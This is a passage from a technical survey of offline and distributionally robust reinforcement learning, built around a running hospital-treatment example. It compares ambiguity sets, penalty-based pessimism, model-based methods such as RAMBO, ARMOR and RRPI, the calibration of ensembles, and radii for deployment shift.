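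$$\Delta_1\lesssim\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SC}{N}}\sum_s\sqrt{d(s)}\;\le\;\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} .$$

The chi-square penalty is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)/n}$, without the factor $S$, because only one value function matters. The same steps give

$$\Delta_1\lesssim\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{SC}{N}}\sqrt{\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{Var}_s(V)}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{SC}{(1-\gamma)^3N}} .$$

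The last step of the argument bounds the average variance per time step. A policy's total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its variance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. That variance is the sum of contributions from all the time steps, so the average per time step is at most of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the values range up to 100, but the average variance is at most of order 100 instead of 10,000. Setting each bound equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives the two dataset sizes.

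The burn-in cost of the chi-square set is of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,S\,C\,\mu_{\min}^2},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state–action pair that can occur in the data. Take 100 states, two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $C=2$. If all 200 pairs are equally common, the burn-in is about 20,000 records. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in 100,000, it is about 5 billion, far more than the 200 million in the main term for $\epsilon=1$. The rarest pair counts even if the target policy never uses it. An unusual treatment that a few doctors once tried can therefore weaken this guarantee, although covering one good policy is supposed to be enough.

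The chi-square radius in the theorem is also large. With a million records in total, it is about $1{,}350/n$, roughly 350 times the $3.84/n$ that gives an approximate confidence interval for one average. For a pair with 500 records, the adversary could lower the average by 1.6 standard deviations. The theorem shows how the required data grow, but a hospital would be unlikely to use its constants.

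#### Does one set lie inside the other?

Wang and Zou state that the chi-square set is a subset of the total variation set. They rely on the inequality $\lVert P-Q\rVert_1\le\sqrt{2\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)}$. With their printed radii, and when the total variation radius is below its cap of 1, the inequality gives the result only if

$$S\;\ge\;192\cdot\frac{\log\!\big(4SAN/((1-\gamma)\delta)\big)}{\log(SA/\delta)} .$$

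The ratio of logarithms is greater than 1 and grows with $N$. For two actions, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million records, the condition requires about 570 states. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the sharper bound $\lVert P-Q\rVert_1\le\sqrt{\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)}$. This replaces 192 with 96 and lowers the requirement to about 300 states.

The claim can fail when there are fewer states. Suppose there are 100 states, and the next states after some treatment fall into two equally likely groups. With 5,000 records of that treatment, the chi-square set contains distributions 0.26 from the centre in total variation, while the total variation radius is 0.14. The smaller dataset requirement comes from the variance calculation, so it doesn't depend on this claim.

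Giving up containment also means that the worst-case value over the chi-square set is no longer a certified lower bound on the policy's true value. The theorem guarantees only that the policy will do nearly as well as the target. Wang and Zou write both that the robust value may not be conservative and that it remains a pessimistic estimate, but their proof supports only the first statement.

### Penalties instead of sets

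Most theory for offline reinforcement learning uses no ambiguity set. The learner solves the empirical decision process with a penalty subtracted from the reward of each state and action, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer records. Any robust update can take the same form:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat P_{s,a}V-b(s,a,V)\big\},$$

$$b(s,a,V)=\gamma\Big(\hat P_{s,a}V-\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}qV\Big).$$

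The penalty is the amount by which the adversary can lower the average next value. For the 500 records of drug A in the three-state example, the penalty was $0.83\gamma$ with the total variation set and $0.34\gamma$ with the chi-square set of radius $3.84/n$.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of order $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$, from Hoeffding's inequality, which takes account of only the range of values. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of the variance as well. Their penalty is of order

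$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)}{n}}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,n}.$$

The table compares the methods for 100 states, $\gamma=0.99$, $C=2$ and an error of 1, where the highest possible value is 100. All numbers leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of the dataset size | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation set, Wang and Zou | $S^2C/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ | 2 trillion |
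| Hoeffding penalty, Rashidinejad and colleagues | $SC/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2)$ | 2 trillion |
| Chi-square set, Wang and Zou | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, plus burn-in | 200 million, plus burn-in |
| Bernstein penalty, Li, Shi and colleagues | $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ | 200 million |

The total variation set and the Hoeffding penalty need the same amount of data here only because $S = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The set needs less data than the penalty when there are fewer states, and more when there are more states.

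Li, Shi and colleagues use a clipped version of $C$, as do Wang and Zou. It replaces $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ with $1/S$ wherever $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is larger than $1/S$. If the records are spread evenly over all states and actions, the clipped coefficient is at most $A$, while $C$ itself can be as large as $SA$.

The chi-square set and the Bernstein penalty still differ when the recorded outcomes show no variation. The Bernstein penalty has a second term, of order $1/n$, that stays positive in this case. If all 500 patients on a drug became mild, the chi-square adversary cannot change the estimate, because it can only reweight recorded outcomes, but the Bernstein penalty still allows for a rare bad outcome. This difference may partly explain why Wang and Zou's analysis needs a burn-in and that of Li, Shi and colleagues does not.

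On the other hand, a robust update always averages the next value over some probability distribution, so the result can't fall below the lowest possible value. A penalty can push it lower, which is why Li, Shi and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. Some penalties therefore don't correspond to any ambiguity set. An ambiguity set also shows which transition probabilities would make a policy fail, so doctors can judge whether those probabilities are plausible.

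The proofs also have different aims. A penalty method usually has to subtract at least the error $\gamma\lvert(\hat P_{s,a}-P_{s,a})V\rvert$ at every state and action, so that its final value is a lower bound on the policy's true value. Proving that the penalty is large enough is hard when the learner reuses its records at every update, because $V$ then depends on the same data as $\hat P$. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid this by using fresh records for each update, which wastes data. Li, Shi and colleagues reuse all the records. They closely approximate $V$ with a function that does not depend on the records from state $s$, and then apply Bernstein's inequality to that function.

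Wang and Zou compared a robust learner with a naive learner and with the method of Li, Shi and colleagues. They used a random decision process with 30 states and 20 actions, and a small grid world in which an agent crosses a frozen lake. In one version of each test, half of the records came from following the optimal policy and the rest from taking a randomly chosen action. Over ten runs, the two cautious methods approached the optimal policy at similar rates, while the naive learner was much slower and sometimes settled on a worse policy. These tests are too small to show a difference between sets and penalties.

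### Bounds for a policy before it goes into use

A hospital may already have a new policy, perhaps written by a committee, and only want to know how well it would work. Estimating a policy's value from another policy's records is called *off-policy evaluation*. A common method weights each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is than the doctors to produce it. This weight is the product of the ratios for each week. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each recorded drug, a 20-week trajectory gets a weight of $2^{20}$, or about a million, so a few patients can dominate the estimate.

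Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these products by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. For every state, they put a Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution of the doctors' action and the next state. The new policy's lowest and highest values over these balls are the ends of a confidence interval, up to a correction of order $1/n$. The method requires that the records come from the behaviour policy and the true kernel, that the doctors sometimes used every action in every state, and that their prescribing probabilities are known or accurately estimated.

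For a state with $n_s$ records, the radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\tau_s}{n_s}}\times\text{the largest distance between two outcomes},$$

where $\tau_s$ sets the confidence level and grows only logarithmically with $n_s$ and the number of states. The interval narrows like $1/\sqrt{n_s}$. In large state spaces it is wider than necessary by a factor of about $\sqrt S$, because the adversary can make the most harmful error in every state at once, whereas real errors partly cancel.

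The theorem that makes the interval computable also limits the radius. Suppose the doctors prescribe two drugs equally often, while the new policy gives drug A 75% of the time. The records then get weights of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The adversary can push the average weight above 1 by making A more common in the records, and the repeated updates may then fail to converge. If all outcomes are one unit apart, the theorem guarantees convergence when the radius is below $(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$. For three states and about 95% confidence, a radius that small requires roughly 11,000 records per state at $\gamma=0.9$ and nearly 2 million at $\gamma=0.99$. If the new policy matches the doctors', all the weights are 1 and the radius needs no limit.

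Wang and colleagues instead fix the radius of the set in advance to account for deployment shift. More records make the estimate of the worst case over this set more precise, but they do not shrink the set.

### The case against pessimism

A worst-case guarantee may seem to justify a pessimistic choice, but other rules can have equally good guarantees. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, consider a single decision between $k$ treatments, where treatment $i$ has $n_i$ records and an observed average $\hat\mu_i$. They study all rules that choose the highest value of

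$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}} .$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the naive rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which favours treatments with few records. The *regret* of a rule is the expected difference between the true average of the best treatment and that of the treatment the rule picks. If $|\alpha|$ is at most the usual confidence width, the worst-case regret is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$, up to logarithms, and no rule has worst-case regret of a smaller order.

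The two-treatment example shows why a worst case cannot separate the rules if it allows the single record to belong to either the better or the worse treatment. If the record belongs to the worse treatment, the pessimistic learner almost always chooses correctly. If it belongs to the better one, so that the true averages are 0 for treatment 1 and 1 for treatment 2, the pessimistic learner chooses correctly about 2% of the time and the naive learner about 84% of the time.

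Xiao and colleagues also show that for any rule, there is a problem on which some other rule with a good worst-case guarantee has far lower regret, and the ratio between their regrets has no upper limit as the data grow. In their simulations with 100 treatments, the pessimistic rule did best when the records concentrated on a good treatment, and the optimistic rule did best when the good treatments had few records.

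One reply is that the worst case should include only problems with a limited $C$. The best treatment is then guaranteed about $N/C$ records, which rules out the version of the example where it has only one. Pessimism then has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{C/N}$, while the naive rule can fail however large $N$ is. Whether this restriction is reasonable depends on how the records were produced. Doctors tend to repeat treatments that work, which keeps $C$ small for good policies. But a new drug may have few records only because it is new, and a pessimistic learner would then keep prescribing the old one.

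Xiao and colleagues offer two further arguments for pessimism. If a randomly chosen subset of $m$ out of $k$ treatments is well recorded, their regret bound is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

That is 50% for two treatments, but 99.6% for ten treatments of which five are well recorded. The comparison uses upper bounds on regret, though simulations showed the same pattern. In their other argument, Xiao and colleagues divide the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best treatment's value. By this measure the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the naive and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. However, the measure gives less weight to regret when the best treatment has few records, which is when the pessimistic rule does badly. They accordingly present the result as a description of when pessimism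 helps, and it doesn't give a hospital an independent reason to adopt the measure.

The hospital could also apply the regret criterion directly to an ambiguity set. With the total variation sets from the three-state example, the average value lies between 5.67 and 7.33 for drug A and between 5.38 and 9.81 for drug B. A has the higher worst-case value, but by choosing it the hospital could lose up to $9.81-5.67=4.14$ compared with B. By choosing B, it could lose at most $7.33-5.38=1.95$ compared with A. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore means choosing B. For two options, this rule always selects the one whose interval has the higher midpoint, so with symmetric intervals it makes the same choice as the naive learner. The data can't determine whether a guaranteed level of health matters more than the risk of missing a better treatment, so the hospital has to decide.

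Pessimism can also be less efficient than imitation when the data are very good. In a problem with a single decision, $C<2$ means that the best treatment makes up more than half of the records on average. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the regret of choosing the most frequent treatment then falls exponentially with $N$. If each of 100 records has an 80% chance of showing the best treatment, the chance of choosing wrongly is below one in a billion. The pessimistic rule's general guarantee on regret is of order $\sqrt{C/N}$, or about 0.11. But a learner that counts records has to know that $C<2$, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule cannot achieve the best rate for all values of $C$ without such knowledge. When there are at least two kinds of patient and the learner makes one decision for each, the pessimistic rule is optimal over the whole range of $C$, up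 to logarithms, even without this knowledge.

### Where the bounds stand in 2026

For finitely many states and independently drawn transitions, theorists have largely settled how much data an offline learner needs. Chen and colleagues' monograph, dated November 2026, gives an upper bound of order $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ for the Bernstein penalty and a lower bound for every method that differs only by logarithmic factors. The upper bound holds for every error up to the maximum possible value, so it applies without a minimum ("burn-in") sample size. The lower bound concerns specially constructed hard problems, and easier ones may need much less data.

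The learner can find a good policy without estimating the whole kernel. With 1,000 states, ten actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $C=2$ and an error of 1, it needs on the order of 2 million records, while the kernel has about 10 million entries. When $C$ is close to 1, the offline learner needs about $A$ times fewer records than one that samples every state-action pair equally often, because it uses no records on bad actions. This comparison is for the value averaged over a given starting distribution.

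Real patient records form trajectories, so successive transitions are not independent draws. Li, Shi and colleagues handle complete trajectories for problems that end after $H$ steps, with a kernel that may change at each step. They split the dataset in two and use one part to decide how many transitions to keep from the other. Their method needs about $H^4SC/\epsilon^2$ transitions, which is again the best possible order.

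Methods that learn values directly, without storing an estimated kernel, need less memory but don't yet have equally strong guarantees. Among the Q-learning variants that Li, Shi and colleagues list, the best reaches the optimal order only after about $SC/(1-\gamma)^5$ records, or 2 trillion in the example with 100 states. According to Chen and colleagues, it is an open question whether any such method can be optimal at all dataset sizes and keep its memory advantage. The bounds also become useless when there are too many states to list, and the learner must then assume that some chosen class of functions can represent the values or the kernel. Steier lists violations of that assumption among the open problems, because current theory doesn't sharply describe how the resulting error combines with sampling error and poor data coverage.

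## Offline reinforcement learning with learned models

Suppose the hospital stops grading patients as mild or severe and instead records their blood pressure, temperature and twenty laboratory results. No two patients match exactly, so almost every combination of state and action has at most one record, and the learner can no longer estimate transition probabilities by counting. It has to assume that similar patients respond similarly, which it does by choosing a *model class* $\mathcal M$, a collection of candidate transition kernels, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent.

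The *maximum-likelihood* model $\hat P$ is the member of the class that gives the recorded next states the highest probability. The ambiguity set contains every model in the class that fits nearly as well:

$$\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}=\Big\{P\in\mathcal M:\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\hat P(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}{P(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}\le\zeta\Big\}.$$

If there are finitely many states and the class includes every kernel, $\hat P$ is the empirical kernel, and the condition becomes

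$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{n(s,a)}{n}\,D\big(\hat P_{s,a}\,\|\,P_{s,a}\big)\le\zeta .$$

This is a weighted average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. State–action pairs without records have zero weight, so the adversary can do anything there.

A smaller model class limits the adversary even where there are no records. Suppose 24 of 40 younger patients improved on drug A, and no older patient ever took it. If the class allows any effect of age, an older patient's chance of improving can be anything from 0 to 1. If every model in the class gives all ages the same chance, then with $n\zeta=1.92$ the range is about 0.45 to 0.74 for everyone. The narrower range for older patients comes entirely from this assumption. If only 30% of older patients would improve on drug A, the set excludes the true model, and more records of younger patients only narrow the range around a value that is wrong for older patients.

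### A guarantee for any model class

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analysed Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization (CPPO), which chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over a set of models that fit the data well. One version uses the likelihood condition above to define this set. The other limits each model's squared total variation distance from $\hat P$, averaged over the recorded states and actions. For a class of $|\mathcal M|$ models, both use a tolerance of order $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$.

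If the true kernel $P^*$ belongs to the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$R(\pi,P^*)-R(\hat\pi,P^*)\;\le\;\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}_{\pi}\,\log(c'|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy CPPO chooses and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The proof uses containment in the same way as the earlier argument about width, so only the data coverage of the comparison policy matters. Because of the logarithm, going from a million candidate models to a trillion less than doubles the data needed. For infinite classes, a measure of the class's complexity replaces $|\mathcal M|$.

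The coefficient

$$C^{\dagger}_{\pi}=\sup_{P\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^*)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P,P^*)^2\big]}$$

compares a model's error where the policy goes with its error on the data distribution $\mu$. It never exceeds the concentrability coefficient and can be much smaller. In the drug A example, a policy that treats only older patients has infinite concentrability. But if age really makes no difference and every model in the class agrees, each model is equally wrong at all ages and $C^{\dagger}_{\pi}$ is 1.

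Such a general result requires more data than a specialised one. For finitely many states, Uehara and Sun's bound requires on the order of $S^2AC/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ records. That is 4 trillion in the earlier example with 100 states, where the best method needed 200 million. They also acknowledge that assuming the class contains the true kernel is usually considered stronger than the corresponding assumption about value functions. However, CPPO does not require value functions to stay inside a chosen class after every Bellman update, a requirement of many model-free methods.

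Nobody knows how to run CPPO efficiently in general. The tolerance applies to an average over the whole dataset, so the adversary can fit most patients well and concentrate its errors on the few where they lower the policy's value most. The set is therefore not rectangular, and even evaluating one policy can be NP-hard. When the models are neural networks, the set is also not convex, and the learner must search it again for every policy it considers.

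### Training the model against the policy

RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, built as a practical version of CPPO, replaces the exact search with gradient descent. They start from the problem of minimising $R(\pi,P)$ subject to the total variation constraint. A Lagrange multiplier turns the constraint into a penalty for fitting the data badly. In principle the learner should adjust the multiplier until the constraint holds, but RAMBO keeps it constant and, equivalently, puts the weight on the value term. It also replaces the total variation penalty with the ordinary likelihood loss. The model's parameters $\phi$ then minimise

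$$\lambda R(\pi,P_\phi)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\phi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i).$$

The gradient of the value term is proportional to an average, over simulated steps, of

$$\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log P_\phi(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $Q(s,a)$ the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a simulated next state is better than expected, the update makes it less likely. For recorded states and actions the likelihood term outweighs this effect, but elsewhere little opposes it. RAMBO alternates between simulating a few steps from recorded states, improving the policy on real and simulated data, and updating the model.

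This procedure no longer has a known radius, because a fixed $\lambda$ corresponds to a different tolerance for each policy and dataset. The worst-case value is also no longer a certificate, because an inexact search over models stops at a model that is not the worst, and the resulting value is too high. An inexact search over the dual only makes a certificate too low.

RAMBO did well for its time on D4RL, a collection of simulated robot datasets scored so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. It averaged 68.9 on 12 walking and running datasets, the best of the methods tested. Without the adversarial updates, it averaged 57.9. But on six maze datasets it averaged 11, while the model-free method IQL averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues also chose RAMBO's settings for each dataset by trying them in the simulator, which a true offline learner cannot do. Choosing them from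 the training values instead lowered the walking and running average to 65.5.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that the weight $\lambda$ is hard to tune. On one dataset, weights up to 0.005, including the published 0.0003, gave about the same value estimates as no adversary. Weights of 0.05 and 0.1 made the estimates diverge to large negative numbers. Rigter and colleagues' comparison suggests that the small weight still improves scores overall, but the weight gives the user little control over how cautious the policy is.

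Qiao and colleagues' alternative, ROMI, finds the lowest value within a distance $\xi$ of each recorded next state and trains the model to predict states of about that value. This lowest value is the worst case over a set in which no outcome may move further than $\xi$. They present it as the exact worst case over an ordinary Wasserstein set, but that set is less strict, so its worst case could be lower.

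### Doing no worse than a reference policy

A hospital that already has a treatment policy may mainly want to avoid making things worse. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed ARMOR for this purpose. It uses a likelihood-based set, but the adversary minimises the learner's advantage over a reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}}\big[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)\big].$$

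The learner can always choose the reference policy, whose advantage is zero under every model, so the maximum is at least zero. If the confidence set contains the true model, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, even if the records contain none of the actions the reference would take. This guarantee still holds if the radius is too large.

In the earlier three-state example with total variation sets, ordinary pessimism chooses drug A. ARMOR keeps whichever drug the doctors currently prescribe, because either drug could turn out worse than the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR cannot improve on a reference policy that is the best policy for *some* model in the set, even the most optimistic one, and conclude that choosing the reference amounts to choosing the goal.

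The practical version of ARMOR turns the constraints into penalties with fixed weights and trains a single network as the model. In 14 tests, the reference policy imitated an expert whose actions were often missing from the data. ARMOR's policy was clearly better than the reference in five tests, and the confidence intervals overlapped in any test where it did worse. But gradient descent may stop before it finds the worst model, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can then be worse than the reference.

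### Ensembles as ambiguity sets

A simpler approach is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat them as the whole confidence set. Researchers began using such ensembles in offline reinforcement learning in 2020 to detect unreliable predictions. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, and MOReL ends a simulated episode with a bad outcome where the networks disagree too much.

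Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, take the worst case over the members instead. Their method, RRPI, fits each network $P_1,\dots,P_N$ to the data by maximum likelihood and repeats the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{i}\;\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_i(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\alpha\log\mathbb E_{a'\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s')}\,e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\Big].$$

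Here $\mu$ is the previous policy. The expression in brackets is the highest average value the learner can get at $s'$ if it pays $\alpha$ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\mu$. The policy that achieves it is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

and it becomes the next $\mu$. Suppose two drugs have robust values of 7.0 and 6.8, the old policy prescribes them equally often, and $\alpha=0.1$. The new policy gives the better drug 88% of the time. If the values stay the same, the next one gives it 98% of the time.

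Lin and colleagues prove that, with exact computation, each new policy has a worst-case value at least as high as the previous policy's. Keeping the old policy would incur no penalty, so the new policy's penalised worst-case value cannot be lower than the old policy's worst-case value, and removing the penalty cannot lower it.

Because the update picks the worst network separately for each state and action, the adversary can follow one network at one state-action pair and a different network at the next. The set is therefore rectangular and contains many more kernels than the $N$ fitted ones, and the theorems are best read as applying to this larger set. In practice, RRPI approximates $Q$ and the policy with neural networks and estimates the averages from samples. A more serious gap is that the set is not tied to the amount of data or to a failure probability $\delta$, so no theorem bounds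 the probability that it contains the true kernel.

#### Benchmark results

Lin and colleagues tested RRPI on 18 D4RL datasets, six for each of three simulated robots, with four random seeds. They took most of the other methods' scores from the original papers. The last column gives the average score on the nine datasets that contain data from a partly trained policy, the experience gathered while training that policy, or a mixture of its data and an expert's.

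| Method | Approach | All 18 datasets | Nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRPI | Worst member of an ensemble | 89.1 | 99.2 |
| PMDB | Low percentile over plausible models | 88.2 | 96.3 |
| EPQ | Model-free | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| DMG | Model-free | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| ADM | Learned model | 81.3 | 96.9 |
| CQL | Model-free | 73.7 | 77.5 |
| RAMBO | Adversarially trained model | 68.0 | 83.1 |
| MOReL | Ensemble disagreement | 65.1 | 75.3 |

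RRPI beats PMDB, a method from 2022, on 11 of the 18 datasets. Its lead summed over all 18 is 16.2 points, which comes from a single dataset where RRPI scores 96.4 and PMDB scores 79.9. On the other 17, the two methods are level on average. In the ARMOR paper's own tests, ARMOR averaged 87.6 on the nine datasets in the last column.

The worst-case step contributes to RRPI's scores. When Lin and colleagues replaced the worst network with a randomly chosen one, the score fell on all 18 datasets, by between 1% and 72%, and varied more between runs. They also show that RRPI's value estimates drop where the networks disagree. Taking a minimum almost guarantees this drop, which does not show that the networks disagree where they are wrong.

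#### What performs best now

No method is best on every benchmark in 2026, and several of the strongest do not use a worst case. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) reports averages of 98.5 on D4RL's robot tasks and 85.07 on its mazes for DiffMPC, which keeps optimising the policy while it is in use. Averages like these depend heavily on the choice of datasets, as RRPI's two averages show, so 98.5 against 89.1 does not show which method is better. On NeoRL2, a harder benchmark with delays, disturbances and limited data, *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports the highest total for its own method. TD3+BC, a simple model-free method from 2021, came second, ahead of RAMBO and other methods that learn a model.

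Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether pessimism is needed. Their method, NEUBAY, treats the ensemble as a rough posterior distribution and maximises the average value over its members. Its policy bases each action on what has happened so far, so it can adapt during use. In a small example, one option gives a reward half the time and the other never appears in the data. A learner with a large enough penalty always chooses the known option, whereas NEUBAY's approach is to try the other one briefly and keep it if it is better. A hospital might not accept this approach, because it would mean experimenting on patients.

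Over 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and beat the best previous results on seven. It did best on data from poor policies. It has no penalty to restrain overestimates, so it relies on long simulations, typically of 64 to 512 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, discounting reduces the weight of an overestimated value to 8% at the end of a 256-step simulation, compared with 95% after five steps. RRPI's first author has also moved towards averaging in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026), which uses a pool of 100 models and a belief distribution over them.

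### When the models agree and are wrong

All of these ensemble methods need the members to disagree where they are wrong. The lower bound is valid if, for each state and action the policy uses, at least one member predicts an average next value no higher than the true one. The ensemble doesn't have to include the exact true kernel, which a handful of networks will almost never do. If five members made independent errors, each equally likely to be too high or too low, all five would be too high for about 3% of state–action pairs. If they always made the same error, the figure would be 50%. Networks with the same design and training data are somewhere in between, and a learner that maximises value will favour the pairs where all of them are too high.

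Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, compared predictor disagreement with actual forecast error in RWM-U, a published offline method for a four-legged robot that uses the disagreement of five predictors as a penalty. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one standard deviation of the predictors' average, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal forecast. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the standard deviation by 31, or by 6.6 for single-step forecasts. Even one step ahead, then, about a third of the true values were more than 6.6 standard deviations from the average. These values were far outside the range of the five predictions, since no member of a group of five can be more than two standard deviations from the group's average.

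This is partly because RWM-U's members share most of their network and each receives the group's average prediction as its next input. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the fraction within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. Fully separate networks did better still. Their one-step squared error was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 7.6 times for comparable ensembles with a shared network, although this comparison used only four test trajectories. RRPI also trains separate networks, so its set may be less undersized.

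Rescaling disagreement helps only partly. *UNIQ* (2026) calls disagreement a reliable sign of uncertainty whose scale depends on the task, and corrects the scale by conformal calibration. In Singh's tests, the scale also depended on how far ahead the model was predicting, so no single factor could correct it. Using a separate factor for each forecast length brought the share of values within one standard deviation close to 68%, but only 84% fell within two, instead of 95%. On episodes the models had not seen, 72 of 180 of these corrections met the calibration target. Singh's study covers one robot with one gait and trains no policy, so it does not show how much these errors would affect a policy's performance.

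Rescaling disagreement cannot help if disagreement also fails to rank the errors. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. When the pusher made unfamiliar movements, the prediction error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as for familiar ones, but the models' disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. An offline learner faces this situation when its new policy reaches states or actions that the data don't cover.

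When the floor became slippery, which is a deployment shift, the error was 2.8 times as large but disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%. Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the models using the block's position but making little use of its past motion, which is where a change in friction shows. Training more models of the same kind would probably not help, since none of them would use the relevant information. These results come from small ensembles on a single task, with much less training than the published model, but the published model did not use the block's motion either.

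The robot could notice the slippery floor by comparing each prediction with the next camera image, since the prediction error roughly doubled. An offline learner cannot use this check when choosing its policy, because it would have to act first.

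## When the environment differs from the one that produced the data

A radius from a concentration bound covers only sampling error, so protection against deployment shift needs a second radius. The designer must choose it using knowledge from outside the dataset, because conditions at two hospitals with identical records can later change in different ways.

Let $P$ be the distribution behind the records and $P^{\text{new}}$ the one that future patients will follow. If $P$ lies within a total variation distance $\rho_n$ of the empirical distribution, and the designer assumes that $P^{\text{new}}$ lies within $\sigma$ of $P$, the triangle inequality gives

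$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat P_n,P^{\text{new}})\;\le\;\rho_n+\sigma .$$

If the assumption about $\sigma$ is right, a set of radius $\rho_n+\sigma$ contains the new distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. More data shrinks $\rho_n$ but leaves $\sigma$ unchanged. The table shows the effect for drug A in the three-state example, with the observed average fixed at 6.5 and $\sigma=0.2$.

| Records of drug A | $\rho_n$ | Certificate, old environment | Certificate, new environment |
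|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.083 | 5.67 | 3.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.026 | 6.24 | 4.24 |
| 50,000 | 0.008 | 6.42 | 4.42 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.50 | 4.50 |

In the earlier example where the illness changed, the average fell to 5. The certificates for the old environment are all too high for these patients, but those in the last column are all valid.

A designer can choose $\sigma$ by starting from a scenario like this one. If doctors think the critical share could double from 20% to 40%, with the increase drawn equally from the other two groups, the total variation distance is 0.2. A Kullback–Leibler set needs a radius of 0.107 to include the same scenario, and a chi-square set needs 0.253. Records from earlier years or other hospitals can also suggest how far distributions tend to move, if future changes resemble past ones. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement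 Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, take the radius as given and leave how to tune it to later work.

Wasserstein radii add up in the same way, but Kullback–Leibler radii do not, because that divergence violates the triangle inequality. When none of 500 patients died, the earlier Kullback–Leibler confidence set allowed an old death rate of up to 1.9%. A Kullback–Leibler shift set of radius 0.1 around a distribution with that death rate allows a new death rate of up to about 10.6%. The same shift set drawn directly around the empirical distribution would allow no deaths, because it could only reweight recorded outcomes.

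### Learning around an unknown centre

Once the designer has fixed a distance and a radius $\sigma$, every kernel $P$ has its own shift set $\Phi(P)$, which contains the environments that might replace it. The learner wants the policy with the highest robust value,

$$R_\Phi(\pi,P)=\min_{Q\in\Phi(P)}R(\pi,Q).$$

It doesn't know $P$, so it doesn't know where the shift set lies.

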